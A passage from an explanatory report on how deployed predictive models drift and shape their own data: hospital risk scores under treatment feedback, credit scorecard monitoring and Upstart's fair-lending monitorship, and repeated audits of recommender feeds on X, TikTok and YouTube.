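|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 150 | 30%, 150 |
| 2 | 15%, 300 | 15%, 225 |
| 3 | 30%, 150 | 22.5%, 188 |
| 4 | 15%, 300 | 18.8%, 206 |
| Eventually | Keeps alternating | 20%, 200 |

Under proportional treatment, the model's predicted risk settles at 20%, and it is perfectly calibrated because 20% of patients do deteriorate. Yet 50 more patients in each group deteriorate than if the hospital had kept the original model, whose predictions looked wrong by a factor of two. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. The score could settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment than the patient needs and leaving the real risk at 30%.

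### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are about. Standard machine learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. They instead write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

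$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is a case with its inputs and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. A model $\theta_S$ is stable if no other model would do better on the data that $\theta_S$ produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model $\theta_O$ is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data that the candidate itself would produce:

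$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_O=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

In the hospital example with proportional treatment, the stable model predicts a risk of 20%, while the optimal model under squared-error loss predicts 27.5%. The higher prediction leads to more treatment, so only about 16% of patients deteriorate and the optimal model overestimates the risk. Its average squared error is still lower (0.149 against 0.160) because rarer events are easier to predict. The stable model would do better in a calibration audit, although more patients deteriorate when it is used.

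The optimal model is also better for patients here, but this is partly luck, since performative risk measures prediction error and not welfare. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. The optimal forecast exaggerates the bias, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. By the same logic, a bank that cared only about prediction error could prefer a model that made doubtful borrowers almost certain to default.

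Perdomo and colleagues also proved conditions under which repeated retraining settles down. The loss must vary smoothly and curve enough to pick out one clearly best model, and a small change to the model must cause only a small change in the data. Each round then shrinks the model's distance from the stable point by at least a fixed proportion. Under proportional treatment, the stated risk's distance from 20% halves each round, from 10 percentage points to 5 and then 2.5. The treatment threshold violates the last condition, because lowering the stated risk from 21% to 19% takes treatment away from everybody.

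If the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together, at least for losses that meet similar conditions. If the response is stronger, the two models can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems if it also uses data collected under earlier versions of the model. This may reduce the swings in a hospital's predictions, but data that mix treated and untreated patients still do not show what the risk would be without treatment.

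The theory simplifies by assuming that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. It therefore leaves out ageing populations, new treatments and every other outside source of drift. Real hospitals face these as well as feedback, and a falling event rate looks much the same in the records whichever of them caused it. The falling calibration slopes in the four hospital systems discussed earlier could also have come from feedback, outside drift or both.

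### Successive models in a simulated hospital

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 intensive care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. In one experiment, they split the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They simulated its use in the next period by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for a set share of the patients it had correctly flagged. They retrained the model on the altered records, set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

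In a simulation where using the model saved only 5% of the patients it correctly flagged, AUROC was 0.74 after one round of retraining, compared with 0.82 in a simulation where the model had no effect on care. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 73 false alarms per 100 survivors instead of 56. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when using the model saved 5% of these patients, and to 0.41 when it saved 50%. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to understate risk.

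Saving ten times as many patients added surprisingly little to the damage. One explanation may be a separate assumption about neglect. Whatever the share of patients saved, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly cleared, to represent patients whom staff overlooked because of a low score. A model that must catch 90% of deaths then needs a lower threshold to find some of these patients, which causes more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages models even without neglect, but their headline figures include neglect.

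Using one model can also spoil the training data for another. In the New York records, a model that predicted acute kidney injury was in use before the researchers trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When using the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 patients survived instead. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

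A third experiment ran the two models side by side. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, this happened to 5,841 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 6,962 of 23,053 death predictions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the loss of specificity in the study's 2023 journal version was 9% to 39% after one retraining and 8% to 15% for the new death model. Models used together lost 1% to 28% of their effective accuracy.

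These figures show what could happen under stated assumptions and were not observed in a hospital. This kind of altered outcome does not affect models that diagnose a present condition, because treatment cannot change what the patient already had at the time of the test.

### Fair lending rules and later credit scores

A rule meant to protect a group of borrowers can also change the group's future data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white borrowers. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. With $\rho$ for the chance of repayment, the expected change is

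$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)$$

which is positive only if $\rho$ is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank profits only when $\rho$ is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore lends to people whose scores should rise on average.

Liu and colleagues then added a rule called demographic parity, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Under this rule, the bank approved so many black applicants who were unlikely to repay that the group's average score fell. Another rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. It produced nearly the same change for black borrowers as seeking profit without either rule. When a default cost the bank ten times its gain on a repaid loan, neither rule reduced the group's average score.

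An audit at launch that checked only for equal approval rates would therefore have passed a policy that later lowered the scores of the people it was meant to help. But the model covers a single round and assumes that rejection does not affect an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are less likely to cause harm if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays.

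Evaluating a lending rule over a longer period can reverse the conclusion about its effects. In a simulation in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), lending without any fairness rule did not change the disadvantaged group's position, while demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually improved both groups' positions. *FairSense* (2025), by contrast, describes a lending system that satisfies demographic parity at launch but becomes unfair as one group's credit scores fall. The strength of this feedback depends partly on the approval threshold, which the bank chooses, and partly on how much a default lowers a credit score, which the bank does not control.

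### Recording what people did

Measuring a feedback loop in a working system requires a record of who acted on the model's output and what they did. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a three-month pilot of such a record in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, which used a model called BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the team examined the pattern in logs from 212 admissions. The unit then stopped sending doctors the alerts from each patient's first hour. The pilot also recorded how staff interacted with the model, but it did not estimate how many organ failures the warnings had prevented.

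When treatments are recorded, analysts can try to build a causal model, which estimates what would have happened to a patient without treatment. Looking only at the untreated patients can understate the risk. Suppose that half of the 1,000 flagged patients have an untreated risk of 36% and the other half 24%, and that doctors recognise and treat the sicker half. The untreated patients then have a risk of 24%, although the average for all 1,000 without treatment would be 30%. A causal model can correct for this only if the records contain whatever the doctors noticed. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system yet collects data of that quality, and note that a doctor often cannot say how far a score influenced a decision.

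Vaid and colleagues tried two simpler corrections. The first gave the model an extra input marking patients whose care it had already influenced, but the model relied too heavily on that input. The second removed those patients from the training data, which left fewer examples of the outcome. Neither restored the lost specificity in the retraining experiment.

### Withholding the score from some patients

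With a randomised holdout, the hospital doesn't need to know why each doctor acted. It withholds the model's scores for a random group of patients, leaves their doctors free to treat them as usual, and retrains the model on that group alone. The retrained model estimates risk under ordinary care, without the original model's influence. Comparing the group's outcomes with those of the other patients also shows whether using the model helps patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a related test that intervenes on a limited number of cases to find out whether predictions change outcomes at all, and suggests repeating it at intervals because the answer may change.

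In the hospital example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients are in the holdout and that none of them would be treated without the score. About 30 of them deteriorate, 15 more than if they had been treated. The hospital learns that the untreated risk is about 30%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. With 400 patients in the holdout, the margin shrinks to 4.5 points, but 60 extra patients deteriorate. Both numbers are smaller than the 150 extra events that followed retraining on treated patients, and they would be smaller still if doctors spotted some of the high-risk patients without the score.

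Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-sized holdout grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$. The cost would be only four times as high for a population eight times as large. The cost of a persistently biased score grows in direct proportion to the population, so the case for a holdout is strongest in large health systems.

That burden falls on particular patients, however, and Chislett and colleagues argue that whether it is acceptable depends on what the model predicts. They contrast SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA estimates the risk of emergency hospital admission over the coming year for people in Scotland, and family doctors can view its scores, which are updated monthly. Withholding a score is unlikely to cause immediate harm, and doctors have many other sources of information. The Epic Sepsis Model issues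 new scores every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need urgent treatment. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout for this model a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because such patients are in no position to give it freely.

Asking for consent also creates a statistical problem, since volunteers may differ from everyone else. Randomising whole hospitals or regions would let each doctor treat all patients alike, but care would then depend on where people lived. Clinical trials are usually justified by real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and a hospital that already knows a score helps patients lacks that justification for withholding it. Withholding scores is easier to justify when a model first comes into use and nobody yet knows whether it helps. A trial in Wales introduced a model that predicts emergency admissions to family practices in a randomised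 order, which provided a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the scores.

The ethical risks of collecting data through random decisions are different outside medicine. A platform can show some users a few randomly chosen videos at little risk to them. A bank can approve a random sample of applicants it would normally reject and learn whether they repay, but some will default and end up with debts and damaged credit records.

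## What happens to credit models when borrowers and the economy change?

After making a loan, a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether the borrower will repay it. For an earlier warning, lenders compare their current applicants with the people whose records they used to build the model. This comparison is quick and easy, but it can miss a change in the economy that doubles losses.

### How lenders validate and monitor a scorecard

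A scorecard turns facts about an applicant, such as current debts and past missed payments, into a single score, and a higher score normally means a lower risk of default. Before using a scorecard, a lender tests it on loans set aside at random from the development data, and often on loans from a later period too. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), the largest gap at any score between the share of defaulters who score below it and the share of other borrowers who do. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), by the US law firm Relman Colfax, gives the example of lenders that accept a model if its KS is no more than 5% lower on the later loans than on the development data.

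Once the scorecard is in use, the lender sorts its applicants into score bands and calculates the population stability index (PSI). With $e_i$ for the expected share of people in band $i$, taken from the development data, and $a_i$ for the actual share now,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

No term can be negative, because its two factors are both positive if the band has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 counts as stable, one from 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and one above 0.25 as a major shift.

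Suppose a lender starts with four bands of equal size, and the shares later move to 20%, 20%, 25% and 35%. The default rates in this example are invented.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Term in the PSI | Default rate at development | Default rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 12% | 24% |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 6% | 12% |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 | 3% | 6% |
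| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 | 1% | 2% |

The terms add up to a PSI of 0.056, which counts as stable. If the default rate in each band had stayed the same, the move towards higher scores would have lowered the overall default rate from 5.5% to 4.7%. Instead the rate has doubled in every band, and 9.4% of borrowers default. The PSI is 0.056 either way because its formula doesn't include outcomes, so it measures covariate shift, as reflected in the scores, but cannot detect concept drift. Checking the model's ranking ability would not help much either, since the bands are still in the right order.

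*On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* treats the population stability index (PSI) as a test of whether the share of people in each score band is the same as at development. The usual PSI thresholds are poorly suited to this test because they ignore sample size. If a lender draws samples of $n$ and $m$ people from the same population and uses $B$ bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly $(B-1)(1/n+1/m)$. With ten bands and 150 people in each sample, that is 0.12, enough to trigger an alert when nothing has changed. With 100,000 people in each sample, it is about 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.05 would reflect a real shift that the usual thresholds would miss. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, trace the index to information theory, which gives lenders a statistical basis for such checks.

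### What a credit score meant after the pandemic

In 2020 the US government sent people stimulus money and let many of them pause their loan payments. A missed payment normally lowers a credit score, but credit reports treated paused loans as if the borrower were still paying. Scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who paused their mortgages and by 7 points among borrowers who did not, according to a Federal Reserve analysis described in Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn’t as reliable POST-COVID*. Fortune (2022) reported that the average score of low-income people with student loans rose from 575 in 2016 to 623 in the third quarter of 2021, while the average for people with similar incomes and no student loans rose from 597 to 622. Because the comparison starts in 2016, part of that rise may predate the pandemic.

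Federal Reserve staff (2021) warned that the gains, which were concentrated among people with low scores, would probably reverse after the relief ended. By the third quarter of 2023, 15.2% of the money that subprime borrowers (those with scores below 620) owed on car loans was at least 30 days overdue, up from about 12% at the end of 2019. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) recalculated the 2023 figure using each borrower's score from the end of 2019, and the subprime rate was 10.4%. The overall rate was 3.5% in both versions, because the loans were the same and only the borrowers' categories differed.

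Many of the more reliable subprime borrowers had moved into higher categories, and those who remained were riskier on average. Moving from the old scores to the new ones lowered the subprime share of car loan balances from 24% to 16.9% and raised the prime share from 44.4% to 54.6%. Across the three categories that Driscoll and colleagues used, these shares give a PSI of about 0.05, so a lender that monitored these three would have seen nothing unusual. Finer bands would give a higher figure, since merging bands can only lower the index.

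The gap between 15.2% and 10.4% probably overstates the pandemic's effect. Four-year-old scores separate good borrowers from bad ones less accurately than recent scores, so the old subprime group would have looked somewhat safer even in ordinary times. Driscoll and colleagues caution that 10.4% is not the "true" rate.

The same credit score may have come to mean a different risk during the pandemic. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, examined people whose scores had risen from below 600 to above 600 over two years. Before the pandemic, their credit card delinquency rate followed much the same path as the national rate. Among people whose scores improved during the pandemic, the delinquency rate exceeded the national rate by a much wider margin. The essay calls this evidence suggestive, and it compares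 these people with all cardholders rather than with others who had the same score.

VantageScore, which produces credit scores, rejects the idea of inflated scores in *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* (2023). It argues that a score is meant to rank borrowers, and that the default risk at any given score is designed to change with the economy. In its data, people scored in September 2020 defaulted less over the next two years than people with the same scores in 2017 or 2018. This is compatible with the St. Louis result, because payment relief prevented defaults while it lasted and left some people with scores they could not sustain, as VantageScore itself expected. A lender that uses scores only to pick its best applicants can tolerate these changes in risk, but one that sets interest rates from a predicted default rate may lose money.

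### Upstart's forecasts in 2021 and 2022

Upstart, a US lending platform, uses machine learning to predict whether applicants will default or repay early, and sets interest rates based on those predictions. Banks and investors fund the loans. On Upstart's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, the company's Paul Gu recalled that every type of borrower was doing better than expected in mid-2021 and that almost every type was doing worse a year later. In March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported an analyst's warning that bundles of Upstart loans from 2021 were deteriorating faster than those from the three previous years. The analyst added that the model had never been through a true recession. The model had that limitation from the start, although the end of government stimulus was a real change in the economy.

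Upstart's chief executive responded that August in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022). He wrote that the loans kept by banks, which went to lower-risk borrowers, were on course to meet or beat their target returns in every quarter from 2018 to 2021. He expected 12 quarterly groups of the riskier loans, which investors had bought, to beat their targets and five to miss. That makes 17 groups, although the period has only 16 quarters. Many of these loans still had years to run, so the returns were forecasts.

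Girouard also argued that the model still ranked borrowers well. Across almost two million loans, default rates rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade, even among people with similar credit scores. This resembles the hospital models whose calibration worsened while their ranking ability did not. However, the figures pooled four years of loans, so they could have hidden a decline in ranking ability during 2021.

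Upstart later published an index of how far the economy raises or lowers defaults on its loans. At 1.0, defaults match their long-run average, and at 1.25 they are 25% higher. Upstart can build a high value into the price of new loans, so a high value alone does not mean that its forecasts are wrong. Defaults exceed the forecast when the index rises after a loan is made (Upstart, 2026). If the company forecasts a default rate of 8% when the index is 1.0, and the index then rises to 1.5 and stays there, about 12% of those borrowers will default. The index comes from Upstart's own models and loans, so it is not an independent check on them.

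### An outside monitor for Upstart's model

A credit model can also treat groups differently, which neither the PSI nor an overall default rate shows. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged more to applicants who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students than to otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding. That December, the parties appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor in an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation. The firm had issued four reports by March 2024.

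Relman Colfax measured disparity mainly with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.87. The firm treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to justify searching for a fairer model. Upstart does not record race, so the tests relied on estimates of race based on people's surnames and addresses.

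Relman Colfax (2021) found that, in data from the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants had a ratio below the 0.90 threshold. Women had a less favourable ratio than men but stayed above 0.90, and Hispanic applicants did better than the comparison group. Black applicants were again below 0.90 when the firm repeated the analysis on data from the third quarter of 2021, and in figures Upstart supplied for the first quarter of 2022. Their disparity was therefore present at the first measurement and did not arise from later drift.

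For Hispanic applicants, the ratio had become unfavourable by early 2022, though it was still above 0.90. That may be drift, but the public reports omit the exact ratios, so the change could be as small as a move from 1.01 to 0.99. The first figure came from the monitor and the last from Upstart, so a difference in method could also explain a small change.

The firm also checked whether any input acted as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, and found no quantitative evidence that one did. It tested inputs one at a time, so it could have missed a combination of inputs that together acted as one.

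### The dispute over a fairer alternative

US law can require a lender to replace a model that disadvantages a protected group if a fairer one would serve its legitimate business needs. Relman Colfax searched for alternatives to Upstart's model by removing inputs and changing the training settings. Its preferred candidate, Model 2, raised the approval ratio for Black applicants but was 4.8 points worse than the existing model on Upstart's confidential error scale. Model 4 would have raised the approval ratio to at least 0.90 for every group but was 15.3 points worse. Assuming the existing model's predictions were correct, the firm estimated that Model 2 would lower the profits of Upstart's funding partners by 3.6% and Model 4 by 12.2%.

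Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. Recommending Model 2 no longer made sense, so Relman Colfax asked Upstart to apply the same search to future versions.

The two sides then disagreed over how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Relman Colfax measured how much the existing model's average error could vary by chance across test batches, and found a range of about 10 points in either direction with 68% probability. It accepted any alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart ran the existing model and the alternative on the same batches and tested the difference directly. If both models do badly on one batch and well on the next, each average is uncertain, but the difference between them may hardly vary, which would make it easy to measure.

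Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but the monitor wanted to know whether the loss of accuracy would matter in practice. A difference can be statistically clear yet trivial. The monitor's range is an awkward measure of importance, though, because it shrinks with more testing. Upstart calculated that testing on 15 batches instead of five would shrink it to about 5 points, so more testing alone could rule out an alternative model.

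A separate experiment gave the monitor's view some support. Relman Colfax trained a simplified baseline model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative performed 8.9 points worse than the baseline on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it outperformed the baseline on two of five batches. A difference measured at approval may shrink once conditions change. The firm advised caution because it had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, which gave the alternative some information from the later period.

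The monitorship ended without agreement on this point. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including enhanced disparity tests before every model update and the 0.90 threshold, but refused to accept alternatives on the basis of the monitor's range. Upstart also proposed a new technique for reducing disparities, mainly for use when a ratio fell below 0.80, but the monitor did not validate it. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if an alternative must match the existing model's performance exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, because they have already tuned the existing model to do well on that measure.

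### Measuring whether an update reduced a disparity

Testing two models on the same cases works well for accuracy, but it is less reliable for disparities. In September 2026, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examined audits that compare an updated model with the original, "frozen" one. Let $g$ be the difference between two groups in a rate such as sensitivity. The audit estimates

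$$D=\frac{100}{T}\sum_{t}\big(|g_{u,t}|-|g_{f,t}|\big)$$

where $u$ is the updated model, $f$ is the frozen one and $T$ is the number of reporting periods. A negative $D$ means that updating reduced the disparity on average, and the unit is percentage points.

Taking absolute values biases the estimate of $D$. Suppose that the frozen model has no disparity and the updated one has a disparity of 5 points, so $D$ is 5. In a finite sample, the frozen model's rates for the two groups will differ slightly by chance, and these differences don't cancel out on average because the absolute value makes them all positive. Ceross and Zhu calculated that with 500 people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger one in each period, the frozen model would appear to have a disparity of about 2 points on average. The audit subtracts these 2 points and estimates $D$ at about 3 instead of 5. Averaging ten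 periods reduces the random spread by two-thirds but doesn't reduce the bias, so the interval narrows around 3 rather than 5.

Two intervals of the same width can differ in reliability. To compute a percentile interval, auditors draw thousands of new samples from the audit data, calculate an estimate from each, and keep the middle 95% of those estimates. A basic interval flips that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is 1 and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3, the basic interval runs from −1 to 2.

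Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits of sensitivity in which the relation between inputs and outcomes drifted for one group. An audit reached a conclusion only if its 95% interval for the change lay entirely above 0.5 points, entirely below −0.5 points, or entirely between those two values. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true change, should be 95%.

| Interval | Coverage | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
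|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, from smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

A lender that switched from percentile to basic intervals would have got nearly five times as many correct answers from the same data. But wrong answers would have risen from three to 43, including 13 findings of a reduction in disparity that had not happened, and the error rate among audits that reached a conclusion would have risen from 3.7% to 10.3%. Neither kind of interval is always better. In the example with a true increase of 5 points, only 12% of percentile intervals contained the correct value, yet 58% of the audits correctly reported an increase and none reported anything false.

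A real reduction in $D$ can also hide harm. In an illustration using US census data on employment, regular updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both versions.

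The simulated audits used controlled histories of logistic regression models, not live lending, so they do not measure how often real lenders draw the wrong conclusion. Real audits would face further problems, such as outcomes that arrive late and rejected applicants who have no outcomes. They would also need a lot of data. If an audit measured a rate among people who default, and 5% of borrowers defaulted, it would need about 10,000 loans to the smaller group in each period to find 500 defaulters in that group.

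### Lending models in 2026

Upstart (2023) reported that, after the missed forecasts, it made calibration its first priority for 2023 and upgraded its model to react faster to the economy. By 2025, the complaint was that the model reacted too much. Upstart (2025) told investors that the share of applications that became loans had fallen from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter because its models had responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Some of those signs soon returned to normal. In American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*, Gu attributed the episode partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and chance variation in the data (sampling variance).

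Any model that adjusts to the latest few months of data can mistake chance variation for a real change. If 3% of borrowers fall behind each month, a group of 2,000 loans will produce about 60 late payers, and chance alone can move that number by a quarter in either direction. Waiting for more data would reduce these false alarms, but in a real downturn the lender would keep outdated loan prices for longer.

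Investors have sued Upstart over model errors in both directions. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reported that a judge had allowed some claims that Upstart misled investors about its model before its business declined. *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes a second suit, in which investors allege that a newer version, Model 22, was too conservative and cost the company revenue. Upstart (2026) put its index of economic conditions at 1.53 in November, below the 2024 peak of 1.68 but still well above the old baseline of 1.0, as it has been since early 2022.

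Much less is public about language models in lending. Lee (2026), in *AI models drift. Do mortgage companies understand the risk?*, warns that the spread of generative AI, and of AI agents that carry out tasks themselves, makes drift more likely in the mortgage business and could lead to harms ranging from poor loan decisions to damaged reputations. Lee does not measure how often this happens. A stable PSI would provide little reassurance about a language model that answers borrowers' questions, because its answers could get worse without any change in who applies.

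## What do repeated audits of recommender systems show?

A hospital or bank model normally stays the same between updates, so researchers can test the same system again later. This is rarely possible with the system that picks posts for a social media feed, because platforms retrain it on new clicks, try out variations on some users and change its settings while it runs. Researchers who repeat an audit after two years may be testing a very different system under the same name.

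### Why a feed has no fixed version

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, so outsiders can see some of what changes. When someone opens the feed, X gathers about 1,700 posts. For each post, a model predicts the probability $p_k$ that the user will take action $k$, such as liking it or replying to it. Each action has a weight $w_k$, and X ranks the posts mainly by the weighted sum:

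$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 such weights in the code X released in 2025, all set to zero by default. X sets the real values while the system runs, and can use different values for different groups of users in an experiment. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights X published in August 2026 reduced the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

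Changing one weight can reorder a feed even when the model's predictions stay the same. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, which was 27 times the weight of a like, so a like had a weight of 0.5. Suppose that the weight of a like has not changed and that no other action affects the ranking. Post A has a predicted 10% chance of a like and 1% chance of a reply, while post B has chances of 2% and 1.5%. Under the old reply weight, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.213 to A's 0.185. Under the new reply weight of 5, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.100 to B's 0.085.

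X has made larger changes too. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer run in the 2025 code. The checkmark is now one input to a ranking model that X has not released, so it may still help by an unknown amount. X also added labels from its language model, Grok, which can get a post removed from the feed as spam or violent. The release still contains the old code, and Bekavac and Mayer warn that a careless reader could report on mechanisms that X has abandoned.

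Two people can also be using different versions of a recommender system on the same day. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes an internal TikTok document about changes meant to stop the feed from repeatedly showing people harmful subjects. TikTok withheld these changes from about 10% of its users as a control group. If TikTok chose that group at random, an auditor who opened ten accounts had a 65% chance of getting at least one without the protection, and could not have known which accounts lacked it.

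### What each kind of audit can compare over time

Many outside audits use automated accounts (sock puppets) that watch, search and click according to a script. Researchers control what each account does, but no real person behaves that way, and platforms try to ban such accounts. In a newer variant, AI agents act as the users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents on X whose political leanings and rules of behaviour stayed fixed.

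Other researchers ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what they see, or to request their own history from the platform under European privacy law and share it. Unlike data from automated accounts, this history can cover the period before the study began. But the volunteers' interests change over the years, and researchers cannot tell them what to watch.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds. This usually requires the platform's help, although X's users can switch feeds themselves. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that outside audits without random assignment can describe what people see but support only limited, correlational conclusions about the cause.

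Let $E(a,c,u)$ be the share of, say, conspiracy videos in what users $u$ see when algorithm $a$ chooses from content $c$. Between a first audit at time 0 and a repeat at time 1, the change is

$$\begin{aligned}E(a_1,c_1,u_1)-E(a_0,c_0,u_0)=\;&\big[E(a_1,c_1,u_1)-E(a_0,c_1,u_1)\big]\\&+\big[E(a_0,c_1,u_1)-E(a_0,c_0,u_1)\big]\\&+\big[E(a_0,c_0,u_1)-E(a_0,c_0,u_0)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The top line shows the effect of the changed algorithm, the middle line shows the effect of changed content, and the bottom line shows the effect of changed users.

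| Design | What stays fixed | What a repeat can show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts with the same script | Users' behaviour | The combined effect of new content and a new algorithm |
| Donated data | Nothing | What real people saw, with all three causes mixed together |
| Random assignment to two feeds | Content and users, within one period | Whether the gap between the feeds has changed |
| Old version kept for a random group | Content and, at first, users | The effect of the new algorithm alone |

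Only the platform can keep an old version running. TikTok did this for a control group, which let the company compare the two versions, but keeping users on an old version can harm them. The internal document concerned a 16-year-old in that group who died by suicide in 2022, after the feed had shown him thousands of videos about sadness and personal struggles. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time, because each feed influences what its users go on to watch, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

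### YouTube in 2019 and 2021

In mid-2019, Hussein and colleagues used automated accounts to measure how watching conspiracy videos affected YouTube's search results and recommendations. YouTube later promised to do more against such videos. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues repeated much of the work for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), expecting to find less misinformation.

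The repeat audit covered the five original topics, which were conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks, aircraft trails ("chemtrails"), a flat Earth, the moon landing and vaccines. For each topic, ten automated accounts watched 40 videos that promoted the theory and then 40 that debunked it, playing up to 30 minutes of each video. After every second video, the accounts ran five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each so that one search would not influence the next. All the accounts appeared to belong to 30-year-olds in Virginia.

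Annotators then labelled 2,914 different videos. A video scored 1 if it promoted a conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked one and 0 if it was neutral or about something else. The score for recommendations is a plain average. For searches, results near the top count for more. With $x_r$ for the label of the result at rank $r$ in a list of $n$,

$$\text{search score}=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n}x_r\,(n-r+1)}{n(n+1)/2}$$

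In a list of three results with one promoting video and two neutral ones, the score is 0.50 if the promoting video comes first and 0.17 if it comes last.

The table compares the scores after the accounts had watched the promoting videos. Lower is better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
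|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
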